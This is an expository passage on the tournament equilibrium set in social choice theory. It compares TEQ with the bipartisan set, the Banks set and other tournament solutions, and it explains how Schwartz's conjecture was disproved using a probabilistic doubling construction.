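The bipartisan set and TEQ agree in every tournament with up to five alternatives, but not always with six. Suppose alternatives 1 to 5 form a ring in which each beats the next two, and alternative 6 beats 1 and 3 but loses to 2, 4 and 5. Choosing from 1 to 5 with equal probability breaks even against each of those five and wins more often than it loses against 6, so the bipartisan set leaves out 6.

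TEQ selects all six alternatives because 6 is a serious challenger of 3. The dominators of 3 are 1, 2 and 6, which form a cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 6 and 6 beats 1. Any retentive set that contains 3 must therefore contain 6, and following the serious challengers from any alternative eventually leads to 3.

In this tournament the bipartisan set is part of TEQ's choice. Seedig presents another tournament, with eight alternatives, in which the bipartisan set and the Banks set each contain an alternative that the other lacks. *Bounds on the disparity and separation of tournament solutions* (Brandt, Dau and Seedig, 2015) describes it as the first known example of this. The two sets share six alternatives, and for many years nobody knew whether they could have none in common.

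### A tournament in which the rules have no winner in common

TEQ and the bipartisan set do not always share a winner. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (Brandt and Grundbacher, 2023) gives a tournament of 36 alternatives in which nine form the bipartisan set and the other 27 form the Banks set, which contains every TEQ winner. Brandt and Grundbacher found the tournament by hand and then checked it by computer.

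The nine alternatives form three cycles of three. Every member of the first cycle beats every member of the second, the second likewise beats the third, and the third beats the first. Each of the nine therefore beats four of the others, one in its own cycle and three in the next, and loses to the other four. Each of the 27 outsiders beats four of the nine and loses to five. A lottery that picks each of the nine with equal probability therefore breaks even against each of them and wins on average against every outsider, so the bipartisan set is exactly these nine.

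The 27 outsiders keep the nine out of the Banks set. A chain within the nine can include members of at most two of the small circles, and at most two members of each, because three of either would form a circle. There are three ways to choose the two small circles and three ways to choose two members from each, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maximal chains of four alternatives. For each chain, one of the 27 outsiders beats all four members and can be added at the top of the chain.

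This would not be enough if a chain headed by one of the nine could include outsiders that keep other outsiders from being added at the top. Brandt and Grundbacher's main task was to arrange the results among the outsiders to prevent this. They take one of the nine, which beats 19 alternatives, and show that for every chain among those 19, one of the same three outsiders beats both the whole chain and the chosen alternative. So the chosen alternative never heads a maximal chain. The tournament has symmetries that carry any of the nine to any other, so the same is true of all nine.

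Other symmetries map any of the 27 outsiders to any other. TEQ does not depend on how the alternatives are named, so it must select either all 27 or none of them. It selects at least one of them and none of the nine, so its choice set is exactly the 27 outsiders. By the same argument, the minimal covering set consists of all 36 alternatives. The minimal covering set contains the bipartisan set, and Laffond and colleagues proved in 1995 that it always shares at least one alternative with the Banks set.

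TEQ selects 27 of the 36 alternatives, each with 17 victories, and rejects the other nine, which have 19 each. The Copeland rule selects exactly those nine. This is a strong example against the idea that TEQ always refines the choices of simpler rules, but Brandt and Grundbacher designed the tournament for this purpose, and it does not show how often such cases arise. Nobody has found a smaller tournament in which the two sets are disjoint. The earlier computer search rules out any with ten or fewer alternatives, so the smallest has between 11 and 36.

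### Which inclusions are known

The table compares TEQ with the rules considered so far. The third column gives the size of the smallest tournament in which the rule and TEQ make different choices, as reported by Seedig.

| Rule | Winners in the five-alternative example | First differs from TEQ at | Always contains TEQ's choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | a, b, c, d, e | 4 alternatives | Yes |
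| Uncovered set | a, b, c, d | 5 alternatives | Yes |
| Banks set | a, b, c, d | 5 alternatives | Yes |
| Minimal covering set | a, b, c | 8 alternatives | Not known |
| Bipartisan set | a, b, c | 6 alternatives | No, they can be disjoint |
| Copeland rule | a | 4 alternatives | No, they can be disjoint |

TEQ and the Copeland rule can choose disjoint sets even with only eight alternatives. In Seedig's example, one alternative has the most victories, but TEQ selects five others. Copeland winners always belong to the uncovered set, though, because an alternative that covers another has at least one more victory than it.

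TEQ also always lies within the iterated uncovered set. But the iterated uncovered set can be larger than the minimal covering set, so this result does not fill in the missing entry in the table.

Brandt and Grundbacher name two inclusions between commonly studied rules that are still open. Both involve the minimal extending set, which Brandt defined by replacing the uncovered set with the Banks set in the definition of a covering set. It is not known whether the minimal extending set always contains TEQ, or whether the minimal covering set always contains the minimal extending set. If both were true, the minimal covering set would always contain TEQ, but a counterexample to either one would not by itself disprove that.

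TEQ and the Banks set can also exclude alternatives when all have the same number of victories, which the other rules in the table never do. Each alternative then wins as often as it loses, so a lottery that gives all of them equal probability breaks even against each one, and the bipartisan set contains them all. The minimal covering set and the uncovered set contain the bipartisan set, so they also select every alternative.

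### How many alternatives each rule selects

Inclusions show which of two rules is more selective, but not by how much. Most mathematical results on this question concern coin-flip tournaments. Fey's result that the top cycle almost always contains every alternative in a large tournament of this kind also holds for the Banks set, and Scott and Fey proved the same for the minimal covering set. No one has proved it for TEQ, but Brandt and colleagues report experiments that suggest it is true there too.

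The bipartisan set is the exception, containing half of the alternatives on average in a random tournament. Fisher and Reeves showed in 1995 that it always has an odd number of members. They also showed that, for odd k, the probability of exactly k members among m alternatives is the number of ways to choose k alternatives from m, divided by 2 to the power m − 1. For five alternatives, the probabilities are 5/16 for one winner, 10/16 for three and 1/16 for five.

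TEQ and the bipartisan set make the same choices when there are at most five alternatives, so these figures also apply to TEQ, which selects 2.5 of five alternatives on average. In *A Further Step Towards an Understanding of the Tournament Equilibrium Set*, Yang (2016) links such small averages to the structure of minimal retentive sets. He proved that no minimal retentive set has exactly four members, and that only two of the 12 non-isomorphic tournaments on five alternatives can be formed by the members of a minimal retentive set.

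Tournaments based on real preferences are far more orderly than random ones. When Seedig wrote his thesis, PrefLib, a public library of preference data, contained 354 tournaments based on majority comparisons. All but nine had a Condorcet winner, so every rule in the table would have made the same choice in about 97% of them. In the other nine, the uncovered set, and therefore TEQ, never contained more than four alternatives, even though one of these tournaments had 242.

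To study cases between these extremes, Seedig simulated elections with 51 voters and between 5 and 30 alternatives, using eight models of how preferences arise. He ran each setting 100 times and averaged the number of winners. In one model, each voter's ranking is completely random. In another, voters and alternatives are points in a plane, and each voter prefers closer alternatives. Others make the rankings similar, for example by treating them as imperfect copies of a common ranking. For comparison, he included a rule that selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and every alternative otherwise.

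The top cycle was hardly more selective than this minimal rule, but all the others were much more selective. They excluded at least 75% of the alternatives on average in every realistic setting with at least ten alternatives where each voter had a consistent ranking, including when those rankings were completely random.

Seedig sorts the rules into five groups, from least to most selective:

1. The top cycle.
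2. The uncovered set and the Banks set.
3. The iterated uncovered set, the minimal covering set and TEQ.
4. The bipartisan set.
5. The Copeland rule and two other rules based on scores.

TEQ's position in the third group matters because its recursive definition made it little more selective in these simulations than the minimal covering set, which is much easier to compute. The averages hide some of the differences between the rules because many of the simulated elections had a Condorcet winner, which every rule selects as the only winner. For the same reason, the number of winners varied widely from one run to the next.

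Brandt and Seedig later published these experiments separately. Seedig concludes that, apart from the top cycle, the rules differ too little in selectivity to choose between them on that basis, and that the choice should depend on properties such as monotonicity and resistance to strategic voting.

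## Which desirable properties does it have, and which depend on Schwartz's conjecture?

If the rules are about equally selective, the case for TEQ has to rest on how its choices respond when the tournament changes. TEQ is always Condorcet-consistent and gives sensible results when several alternatives are near-copies of one another. Its other hoped-for properties depend on Schwartz's conjecture that every tournament has exactly one minimal retentive set. TEQ would have all of them if the conjecture were true. Because it is false, TEQ has none of them in general, though it does have them in small tournaments.

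### Five properties

In *Minimal Retentive Sets in Tournaments*, Brandt and colleagues list five basic properties of tournament solutions, each limiting how the winners may change when the tournament changes.

| Property | Requirement | What a violation would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A winner that gains victories still wins if nothing else changes. | x wins, then also beats an alternative it used to lose to, and no longer wins. |
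| Independence of unchosen alternatives | Results between losers don't affect who wins. | y and z both lose. The result between them flips, and y becomes a winner. |
| Weak superset property | Removing losers creates no new winners. | z loses and withdraws, and y, which had also lost, becomes a winner. |
| Strong superset property | Removing losers leaves the set of winners unchanged. | x and y win. The loser z withdraws, and only x still wins. |
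| Union property | If two sets of alternatives have the same winners, their union has those winners too. | x alone wins from {x, y} and from {x, z}, but all three win from {x, y, z}. |

The strong superset property and the union property together make up stability. If two groups of alternatives each contain all of a set X, a stable rule chooses X from each group exactly when it chooses X from the two groups combined.

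The strong superset property includes the weak one, and together with monotonicity it implies independence of unchosen alternatives. To see why, suppose p and q both lose, and the result between them flips so that p now beats q. If at least one of them still loses, we can remove it from both tournaments without changing the winners of either. The remaining tournaments are identical, so the flip did not change the winners. If both now won, flipping the result back would give q an extra victory, and by monotonicity q would win in the original tournament, where it lost.

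Of the five properties, the Copeland rule has only monotonicity. In the five-alternative example, it selects only a, which has three wins. If b beat e instead of losing to it, b would also have three wins and the rule would select both a and b, even though the only change was between two unselected alternatives. The uncovered set and the Banks set satisfy monotonicity and the weak superset property but not the strong one. In the example, both stop selecting d when e, which neither selects, is removed.

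### Replacing an alternative with a group

A sixth property, composition-consistency, concerns similar alternatives, such as several versions of one proposal. A group of alternatives is a block if every alternative outside it either beats all its members or loses to all of them. A composition-consistent rule chooses as if it first selected the winning blocks, treating each block as a single alternative, and then selected the winners within each winning block.

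Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Replace x with three versions x₁, x₂ and x₃, where x₁ beats the other two and x₂ beats x₃. All three beat y and lose to z, as x did.

| Alternative | Dominators | Serious challengers |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | z | z |
| x₂ | z, x₁ | z |
| x₃ | z, x₁, x₂ | z |
| y | x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁ |
| z | y | y |

TEQ selects x₁, y and z, as composition-consistency requires, because all three members of the original circle win and x₁ is the best version of x. The Copeland rule selects x₁ and z, with three wins each, and drops y, with one. The supporters of y lose out only because their opponents put forward three versions of x instead of one. The top cycle has the opposite flaw, since it selects all five alternatives, including both inferior versions of x.

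The same reasoning works if we replace x with any tournament T. Since z beats each member of T and all of that member's other dominators, z is the member's only serious challenger. Only y dominates z. The dominators of y are exactly the members of T, so y's serious challengers are the alternatives TEQ selects from T. TEQ therefore selects y, z and those alternatives, whether T has one minimal retentive set or several.

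Laffond, Lainé and Laslier proved in 1996 that TEQ is composition-consistent in every tournament. The main step shows that if any outsider beats a block, TEQ chooses the same set from D(b) for every member b of the block. The outsiders that beat b beat the whole block, including any members that beat b. TEQ never selects from outside the top cycle, so its choice from D(b) depends only on those outsiders. The argument does not require a unique minimal retentive set, so the failure of Schwartz's conjecture does not affect it.

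### All or nothing

Laffond and colleagues added further questions to the four that Schwartz had left open, and showed that some of these questions were logically connected. Houy's *Still more on the Tournament Equilibrium Set* (2009) extended this work. The resulting theorem is that Schwartz's conjecture is true if and only if TEQ satisfies any one of these properties in all tournaments: monotonicity, independence of unchosen alternatives, the weak superset property and the strong superset property. The same equivalence holds for the union property.

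For years, nobody knew whether TEQ had any of the basic properties, as Brandt remarked with some surprise in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*. Proving any one of them would have proved them all, and so would proving the conjecture. In his 2012 talk on the subject, Brandt called the situation "all or nothing", meaning that TEQ was either a very appealing rule or a severely flawed one.

### From uniqueness to the strong superset property

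Brandt and colleagues prove one direction of the theorem for a whole family of rules, by induction on the number of alternatives. For TEQ, assume that every tournament has exactly one minimal retentive set, and that TEQ satisfies the strong superset property in all tournaments smaller than the given one. Let R be the set of winners, and remove a loser x.

1. The serious challengers of each winner a stay the same. If x doesn't beat a, then D(a) has not changed. If x does beat a, TEQ did not select x from D(a), because R contains everything that TEQ selects from D(a). Since D(a) is smaller than the whole tournament, we can apply the strong superset property to it, and removing x leaves the choice from D(a) unchanged.

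2. R is therefore still a minimal retentive set. Whether R or any part of R is retentive depends only on the serious challengers of its members, and these have not changed.

3. By assumption, the remaining tournament has no other minimal retentive set, so TEQ selects exactly R.

If several losers leave, we remove them one at a time.

The argument needs uniqueness, but only in the third step. Removing x may change the serious challengers of other losers. In the five-alternative example, removing d deletes the arrow from a to e, but e still loses because an arrow from c remains. In a larger tournament, removing a loser could in principle delete every arrow that enters a group of other losers from outside. The group would then contain a second minimal retentive set, whose members would join the winners.

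### Monotonicity and the union property

With the strong superset property in hand, the other two properties follow by similar inductions.

To prove monotonicity, suppose a wins, but no longer wins once its loss to b becomes a victory. Let R be the new set of winners, and let c be any member of R. After the change, TEQ does not select a from the dominators of c, since anything it selects there must be in R. It did not select a before the change either. If c is b, then a was not among the dominators of c. Otherwise, the change could only have strengthened a within that group, so if a had been selected before, monotonicity in smaller tournaments would have kept it selected. We can therefore delete a from the group, both before and after the change, without altering the choice. The two groups are then identical, so TEQ selects the same alternatives from the dominators of c before and after the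 change. Since this holds for every c in R, R was already retentive in the original tournament. The unique minimal retentive set must lie inside R, which does not contain a, so a did not win originally, contradicting our assumption.

For the union property, suppose TEQ selects the same set X from two groups B and C. Take any x in X. The serious challengers of x within B and within C all belong to X, so they are all in both groups. By the strong superset property, discarding the dominators of x that are in only one group does not change its serious challengers, which are therefore the same in B as in C. Applying the union property to these smaller sets of dominators shows that they are also the same in B and C combined. X is thus a minimal retentive set of the combined group, and by uniqueness the only one.

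### What goes wrong in a counterexample

For the other direction, suppose the conjecture is false, and take a smallest tournament with two minimal retentive sets, X and Y. Let m be its number of alternatives. Every tournament with fewer than m alternatives has a unique minimal retentive set, so TEQ has all five properties in those tournaments. They include the tournament restricted to the dominators of any alternative.

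Every alternative in the tournament belongs to X or Y. If there were another, removing it would leave the serious challengers of every member of X and Y unchanged, by the first step of the induction. X and Y would then be disjoint retentive sets in a smaller tournament, which is impossible. TEQ therefore selects all m alternatives.

**The union property fails.** If we remove any one member of Y, X is still a minimal retentive set by the same reasoning, and it is the only one because the tournament is now smaller. TEQ therefore selects X. Two such smaller tournaments, each missing a different member of Y, together contain the whole tournament, from which TEQ selects both X and Y.

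**Monotonicity fails.** If a member y of Y is changed to beat all the other members of Y, it loses only to members of X, at least two of which beat it, so its serious challengers are all in X. The serious challengers of the members of X stay the same, because the only new results are between alternatives outside X, and independence of unchosen alternatives holds among the dominators of each member of X. X is therefore still a minimal retentive set. Any minimal retentive set that contained y would share a member with X and would have to equal X, which does not contain y. So y is no longer chosen, even though the change only gave it more wins.

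**Independence of unchosen alternatives fails.** After this change, TEQ selects only X. Any other minimal retentive set would contain neither y nor any member of X, so it would still be retentive if y were removed. But removing y gives the same tournament as removing it before the change, and in that tournament X was the only minimal retentive set. Restoring the original results changes only matches between losers, but it makes every member of Y a winner.

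Both superset properties fail once we add an alternative w that beats every member of Y and loses to every member of X. Because w beats no member of X, their serious challengers don't change. Now consider the dominators of some y in Y. Even including w, there are fewer than m of them, because y beats at least one other member of Y. If TEQ did not select w from this group, removing w would not change the selection, so TEQ would select only members of Y, as it did before we added w. This is impossible, because w beats every member of Y, and no outsider can beat every member of a retentive set. TEQ therefore selects w, along with the serious challengers of w in that group, which belong to X.

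Every member of Y thus has a serious challenger in X, and so does w, which loses only to members of X. X is now the only minimal retentive set, so TEQ selects it. Removing w, which TEQ does not select, restores the original tournament, where TEQ again selects every member of Y.

### Why small tournaments are safe

The inductions for n alternatives use uniqueness only in tournaments with at most n alternatives. So if the conjecture holds for every tournament up to some size, TEQ has all five properties in those tournaments. *A tournament of order 24 with two disjoint TEQ-retentive sets* (Brandt and Seedig, 2013) gives this as the reason to look for small counterexamples. The first known disproof of the conjecture yielded only counterexamples with about 10¹³⁶ alternatives, more than any election will ever have, whereas the one in this paper has 24.

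According to Dickey and Terzoglou, the conjecture holds for all tournaments with at most 14 alternatives, so a committee choosing among that many candidates or fewer can rely on all five properties. The smallest counterexample has between 15 and 24 alternatives. The conjecture also fails at every larger size, because adding an alternative that loses to all the others does not change the minimal retentive sets.

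The strong superset property holds for a tournament if every subtournament has a unique minimal retentive set, because the induction passes only through subtournaments. Uniqueness in the tournament itself is not enough. The tournament with w has a unique minimal retentive set, but removing a single loser still changes the outcome. The condition on subtournaments does not cover monotonicity, which also involves tournaments with some results changed.

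### Preferences over sets

Economists usually call a choice rule rationalizable if there is a preference relation such that the rule always selects exactly the alternatives to which nothing available is preferred. In *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, Brandt and Harrenstein (2009) recall Amartya Sen's result that a rule is rationalizable exactly when it meets two conditions. An alternative chosen from a group must also be chosen from any smaller group that contains it, and an alternative chosen from each of two groups must be chosen from their union.

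No Condorcet-consistent tournament solution can satisfy the first condition. When x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, such a solution must select all three. The condition would then require it to select y from {x, y}, but x is the Condorcet winner in that set.

A tournament solution selects a set, so Brandt and Harrenstein ask whether some preference between sets explains its choices. To do so, the preference must make the selected set the only available one to which no other available set is preferred. They prove that such a preference exists exactly when the tournament solution satisfies the strong superset property.

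Suppose first that the selected set X is the only unbeaten one among all the sets available. Removing losers only removes some of its rivals, so X remains the only unbeaten set and the rule must select it again. Conversely, suppose the rule satisfies the strong superset property, and say that X is preferred to Y if the rule selects X when exactly the members of X and Y are available. Let X be the rule's choice from some larger group and Y any other set within that group. Discarding everything outside X and Y removes only losers, so the rule still selects X. X is therefore preferred to every other available set.

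By the union property, a set preferred to both Y and Z is also preferred to their union. In the circle of three, under a stable Condorcet-consistent rule, {x, y, z} is preferred to {x}, although {x} is also preferred to {y}. That sounds strange as a description of what anyone wants, so the relation is best read as a summary of consistent choices.

Sen himself argued against imposing such consistency conditions on rational choice. A modest guest, for example, may refuse the largest piece of cake, so the guest's choice depends on which other pieces are on the plate. Brandt and Harrenstein reply that an alternative here is really a piece of cake together with what is left for everyone else, and that the violation disappears once the model includes this. Their reply leaves room for disagreement about voting. Someone who thinks that losing to a weak candidate is evidence against a candidate has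 a reason to let losers affect the outcome. This objection has little force for a defender of TEQ, because the rule was meant to discount such defeats.

### Resistance to strategic voting

The strong superset property protects a rule against manipulation by adding or withdrawing candidates who would lose anyway. Together with monotonicity, it also protects against some dishonest voting.

Whether a voter gains from a false ballot depends on how they compare sets of winners. Under a cautious comparison proposed by J. S. Kelly in 1977, a voter prefers one set to another only if they like every member of the first at least as much as every member of the second, and some member of the first strictly more than some member of the second. This comparison suits a voter who knows nothing about how the final tie-break will work. A rule is Kelly-strategyproof if no voter can obtain a set they prefer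 in this sense by misreporting their ranking.

The Copeland rule fails this test in the five-alternative example. The three voters rank the alternatives abdce, caebd and debca, and the rule selects a, which the third voter likes least. If this voter submits dbeca instead, swapping e and b, then b beats e and has three wins, as many as a. The rule now selects both a and b, which the third voter prefers to a alone. TEQ selects a, b and c from either set of ballots.

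*Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (Brandt, 2010) shows that set-monotonicity prevents such manipulation. A rule is set-monotonic if the set of winners stays the same whenever a voter moves a losing alternative down in their ranking. Monotonicity and the strong superset property together imply set-monotonicity. Suppose a voter moves a losing alternative y down, so that x now beats y. If y is still not a winner, the strong superset property lets us remove it from the tournament before and after the change without affecting the winners. The two tournaments are then identical, so the winners are the same. If y had become a winner, monotonicity would keep it a winner when its victory over x is restored, but y was originally a loser.

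Set-monotonicity rules out manipulation. Suppose a voter's honest ballot leads to the winning set X, a false ballot leads to Y, and the voter prefers Y to X in Kelly's sense. Let q be the member of Y that the voter honestly ranks lowest. Then no member of X ranks above q on the honest ballot. Consider a third ballot that starts with q and everything honestly ranked above it, in the order of the false ballot, and then lists everything else in the honest order. Changing the honest ballot to this one never moves a member of X below an alternative that it used to be above, so the outcome is still X. Changing the false ballot to this one never moves a member of Y down in this way, so the outcome is also Y. This is impossible because X and Y are different. The argument extends to groups of voters who coordinate their ballots.

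The protection depends on voters ranking all alternatives without ties. Brandt shows that if voters may be indifferent, no Condorcet-consistent rule for three or more alternatives is Kelly-strategyproof. The protection also depends on Kelly's comparison covering few pairs of sets. Two sets that share more than one alternative are never comparable, so a voter with definite expectations about how ties will be broken may still find a false ballot worthwhile. Stability is not necessary for this protection, since the uncovered set is Kelly-strategyproof even though it violates the strong superset property.

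TEQ's resistance to manipulation in Kelly's sense also depends on whether Schwartz's conjecture holds. In elections with at most 14 alternatives and no ties in the ballots, TEQ satisfies monotonicity and the strong superset property, so neither a single voter nor a group can manipulate it in this way. Brandt notes that such manipulation is possible in general.

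## How was Schwartz's conjecture disproved?

Schwartz's conjecture had been open for two decades when it was disproved by a proof that some tournaments have several minimal retentive sets. The proof doesn't identify any such tournament. In his 2012 talk, Brandt recalls that he and other researchers had discarded several incorrect proofs of the conjecture. In August 2011, he and seven co-authors finished a first version of *A counterexample to a conjecture of Schwartz*, which appeared in print in 2013. His co-authors were Maria Chudnovsky of Columbia; Paul Seymour, Ilhee Kim and Gaku Liu of Princeton; Alex Scott of Oxford; Sergey Norin of McGill; and Stephan Thomassé of Montpellier.

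Brandt and colleagues derive a weaker claim from the conjecture, and from that a still weaker one that involves neither TEQ nor retentive sets. They then show that this last claim is false, so the conjecture, which implies it, is also false.

### Two weaker claims

The first step replaces TEQ with the Banks set. A set is Banks-retentive if it contains the Banks set of D(a) for each of its members a. TEQ selects only alternatives in the Banks set, so a Banks-retentive set also contains everything TEQ selects from D(a), and is therefore retentive in the ordinary sense. If Schwartz's conjecture were true, any two retentive sets in the same tournament would share a member, and so any two Banks-retentive sets would too. This statement about Banks-retentive sets is the first weaker claim.

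This claim is easier to handle because the Banks set can be described directly in terms of chains. An alternative beats a chain if it beats every member of the chain, and a chain is unbeaten if no alternative in the tournament beats it. The Banks set consists of the alternatives at the top of unbeaten chains. Every maximal chain is unbeaten, because an alternative that beat it could be added on top. Conversely, extending an unbeaten chain until it is maximal leaves the same alternative at the top, because a new one there would beat the original chain.

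The second weaker claim is that however a tournament is divided into two parts, A and B, at least one part contains an unbeaten chain. Every tournament has unbeaten chains, but the claim rules out the case where all of them mix members of A and B.

In the five-alternative example, let A consist of a, b and c, and let B consist of d and e. The only two-member chain in B is d, e, and a beats both members. But a and b form an unbeaten chain in A, because only c beats a, and c loses to b. The claim therefore holds for this division. In a tournament that violates the claim, every chain in A and every chain in B, however long, must be beaten by some alternative.

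### The doubling construction

To show that the first claim implies the second, suppose that the second fails for some tournament G with parts A and B, so that neither part contains an unbeaten chain. Every chain in A then loses to some member of B. This is because, if we add members of A on top of the chain until no member of A beats it, some alternative still beats the longer chain, and it must come from B. In the same way, every chain in B loses to some member of A.

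Brandt and colleagues take a second copy of G, with parts A′ and B′, and combine the two copies into one tournament. Results within each copy stay as they were. Between the copies, whole groups beat each other in a circle:

| Group | Beats all of | Loses to all of |
|---|---|---|
| A | B′ | A′ |
| B | A′ | B′ |
| A′ | A | B |
| B′ | B | A |

Each copy is now a Banks-retentive set. To check this for a member v of A, we have to show that no member of A′ is in the Banks set of v's dominators, which are some members of G and all of A′. Let u be any member of A′, and take any chain of dominators of v with u at the top.

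1. All members of the chain are in A or A′. None is in B, because u loses to all of B, and none is in B′, because v beats all of B′.
2. The members that are in A, with v added at the bottom, form a chain inside A. Some member x of B beats this chain.
3. Since x beats v, it is one of v's dominators. It also beats everything in A′, as all members of B do. So x beats the entire chain headed by u.

Therefore, no member of A′ heads an unbeaten chain among v's dominators, and the Banks set of those dominators lies within G. The outside alternatives that threaten A all come from A′. B contains the alternatives that beat the chains in A, and it also beats all of A′.

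The same argument works for the other three groups. The outsiders that threaten B come from B′, and A beats them. Those that threaten A′ come from B, and B′ beats them. Those that threaten B′ come from A, and A′ beats them. The two copies are therefore disjoint Banks-retentive sets, which contradicts the first claim. They are also retentive in the ordinary sense, so each contains its own minimal retentive set.

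### Short chains in random tournaments

The remaining step is to find a tournament in which every chain in A loses to a member of B and every chain in B loses to a member of A. The first condition is easy to meet by giving B one member for each chain in A. But B then has an enormous number of members, which form chains of their own, so the second condition is hard to meet.

This would fail if A had very long chains. If A were a single chain, for example, some member of B would have to beat all of A, and no member of A could then beat that alternative. So both A and B must have only short chains.

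Erdös and Moser showed in *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings* (1964) that some tournaments have only short chains. For every n ≥ 2, there is a tournament with n alternatives in which every chain has fewer than 1 + 2 log₂ n members. Their article starts from a question close to voting, namely which directed graphs arise when each arrow records the majority among several rankings.

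For 32,768 alternatives, which is 2¹⁵, the bound is 31, so no chain has more than 30 members. In the proof, a fair coin decides each pair. Any 31 alternatives listed in a particular order form a chain in that order only if all 31 × 30/2 = 465 pairs among them come out the right way, which has probability 2⁻⁴⁶⁵. There are fewer than 32,768³¹ = 2⁴⁶⁵ such ordered lists, so the average number of chains with 31 members is less than one. Some outcome of the coin flips must therefore produce no chain with 31 members, and none with more, because a longer chain would contain one with 31.

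For general n, let s be the smallest whole number that is at least 1 + 2 log n. The average number of chains with s members is less than

nˢ × 2^(−s(s − 1)/2) = (n / 2^((s − 1)/2))ˢ ≤ 1,

because (s − 1)/2 is at least log n. This is an example of the probabilistic method, which proves that an object exists by showing that a random construction produces it with positive probability.

The longest chain can't be much shorter than this. In any tournament with 32,768 alternatives, some alternative beats at least half of the rest. If we keep only the alternatives it beats and repeat the step, we get a chain of at least 16 alternatives.

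### Building the counterexample

Let A be a tournament with 32,768 alternatives and no chain of more than 30. Let B be a set containing, for each chain X in A, one new alternative that beats the members of X and loses to all other members of A. There are at most 32,768³⁰ = 2⁴⁵⁰ such chains, so B has at most 2⁴⁵⁰ members. By the same bound on chains, we can choose the results among members of B so that every chain in B has fewer than 1 + 2 × 450 = 901 members.

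Both requirements now hold. By construction, every chain in A loses to the alternative we added for it. A chain in B has at most 900 members, each of which beats at most 30 members of A. Together they beat at most 900 × 30 = 27,000 members of A, so at least 5,768 members of A beat the whole chain. Neither part contains an unbeaten chain, so the second claim is false. Doubling this tournament produces a tournament with two disjoint retentive sets, which refutes Schwartz's conjecture.

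The number 30 comes from a more general construction. For an even number k, A has 2^(k/2) members and no chain of more than k. A chain in B has at most k² members, which together can beat at most k³ members of A. The argument works if 2^(k/2) is greater than k³, and 30 is the smallest even number for which this is true. With k = 28, A would have 16,384 members, which is less than k³ = 21,952.

Brandt and colleagues say the idea resembles an earlier proof by Laffond and Laslier about another pair of rules. Brandt and Grundbacher later used a similar idea on a much smaller scale in their 36-alternative tournament.

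### Where 10¹³⁶ comes from

2⁴⁵⁰ is about 3 × 10¹³⁵, and adding the 32,768 members of A does not noticeably change the total. Doubling it gives roughly 6 × 10¹³⁵ alternatives, or on the order of 10¹³⁶. In a draft from October 2011, Brandt and colleagues had put the size at about 10¹³⁰. They weren't trying to find the smallest example, and the count is very generous because it includes a separate member of B for every list of 30 alternatives from A, whether or not they form a chain.

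In a random tournament with 32,768 alternatives, the average number of chains of all lengths is about 4 × 10³⁶. At least half of all tournaments of this size have at most twice that many, and fewer than one in 60,000 has a chain with 32 members. We can therefore choose A with fewer than 10³⁷ chains, none with more than 31 members. Chains in B then have at most 246 members, which together beat at most 7,626 members of A. The same construction thus needs only about 2 × 10³⁷ alternatives in total. This is still far more than any election could have, but it shows that the figure of 10¹³⁶ results from how the proof counts chains and does not indicate the size at which TEQ begins to fail.

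### Brandt's weaker conjecture

The same tournament also disproved a conjecture about the minimal extending set, which Brandt had proposed in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*. A set is extending if, whenever we add a single outsider to it, that outsider is not in the Banks set of the enlarged set. Brandt conjectured that any two extending sets in the same tournament share a member, which would have given every tournament exactly one minimal extending set.

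He proved that this follows from Schwartz's conjecture, so it could have been true even if Schwartz's was false. There was some evidence for it. Dutta had already proved the corresponding statement for covering sets. Brandt proved another version, in which only chains of up to four alternatives count, by reducing it to a large but finite number of cases and checking them by computer. He noted that the check gave no insight into how to prove the full conjecture.

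The doubled tournament refutes the conjecture directly, because both copies of G are extending sets and they have no member in common. Any member u of A′ beats all of A and loses to all of B. If u is added to the first copy, any chain that it heads therefore consists of u and possibly some members of A. Some member of B beats u and all of those members of A, so u heads no unbeaten chain in the enlarged set and is not in that set's Banks set. The same is true of any member of B′, because a member of A beats any chain that it heads. The same argument applies to the second copy.

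If the conjecture had been true, the minimal extending set would have been monotonic, satisfied both superset properties and been independent of unchosen alternatives, meaning that results between losers would not affect it. It could also have excluded alternatives when all had the same number of victories. When Brandt proposed the rule, no known rule combined all of these properties. Brandt, Harrenstein and Seedig (2014), in *Minimal Extending Sets in Tournaments*, used the 2013 counterexample to show that the rule violates monotonicity, independence of unchosen alternatives and stability.

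### What an existence proof tells a user

Monotonicity, independence of unchosen alternatives, and the weak and strong superset properties are each equivalent to Schwartz's conjecture, so its refutation means that TEQ violates each of them in some tournament. The proof also puts an upper limit on the size of the smallest counterexample. But it doesn't give the pairwise results of any particular tournament in which TEQ fails, and nobody could write out the doubled tournament in full even if they knew which coin flips to use. The proof shows that TEQ must select at least one alternative from each copy in the doubled tournament, but it doesn't determine which ones.

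The disproof revealed almost nothing about whether TEQ could fail in a choice among 20 candidates. Exhaustive computer checks had found no counterexamples among tournaments with up to 12 alternatives, and the known counterexamples had about 10¹³⁶. Brandt compared that number with the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. He concluded that TEQ was "severely flawed" in principle, but that this had no practical consequences unless a substantially smaller counterexample existed.

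Brandt and Seedig did find one, a tournament with 24 alternatives whose two retentive sets beat each other in the same four-group circle. An earlier search of billions of random tournaments with up to 50 alternatives had found no counterexample. Such a search can show that counterexamples are rare among random tournaments, but it does not rule them out, and a deliberate construction may still produce one of modest size.

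Brandt and Seedig's tournament does not refute Brandt's weaker conjecture, so it added little to what the existence proof had shown about the minimal extending set. According to *Minimal extending sets in tournaments* (2017), this rule violates monotonicity, stability and other properties in general, but satisfies them in all tournaments with up to 12 alternatives and in every random tournament encountered in computer experiments. In their 2014 paper, Brandt and colleagues argued that the rule therefore has these properties for all practical purposes, and saw this as a possible criticism of judging rules by their formal properties. They asked what it means for a rule to violate a property if nobody knows a concrete violation, and perhaps nobody ever will.

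The history of TEQ weakens the practical half of that argument, because the known counterexamples to Schwartz's conjecture were also astronomically large until someone found one with 24 alternatives. Whether a violation matters to a committee depends on how small a tournament it can occur in and how often real preferences produce such tournaments. A proof like this one gives an upper bound on the minimum size but doesn't show how often such tournaments arise.

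## How does stability fail in the 24-alternative example?

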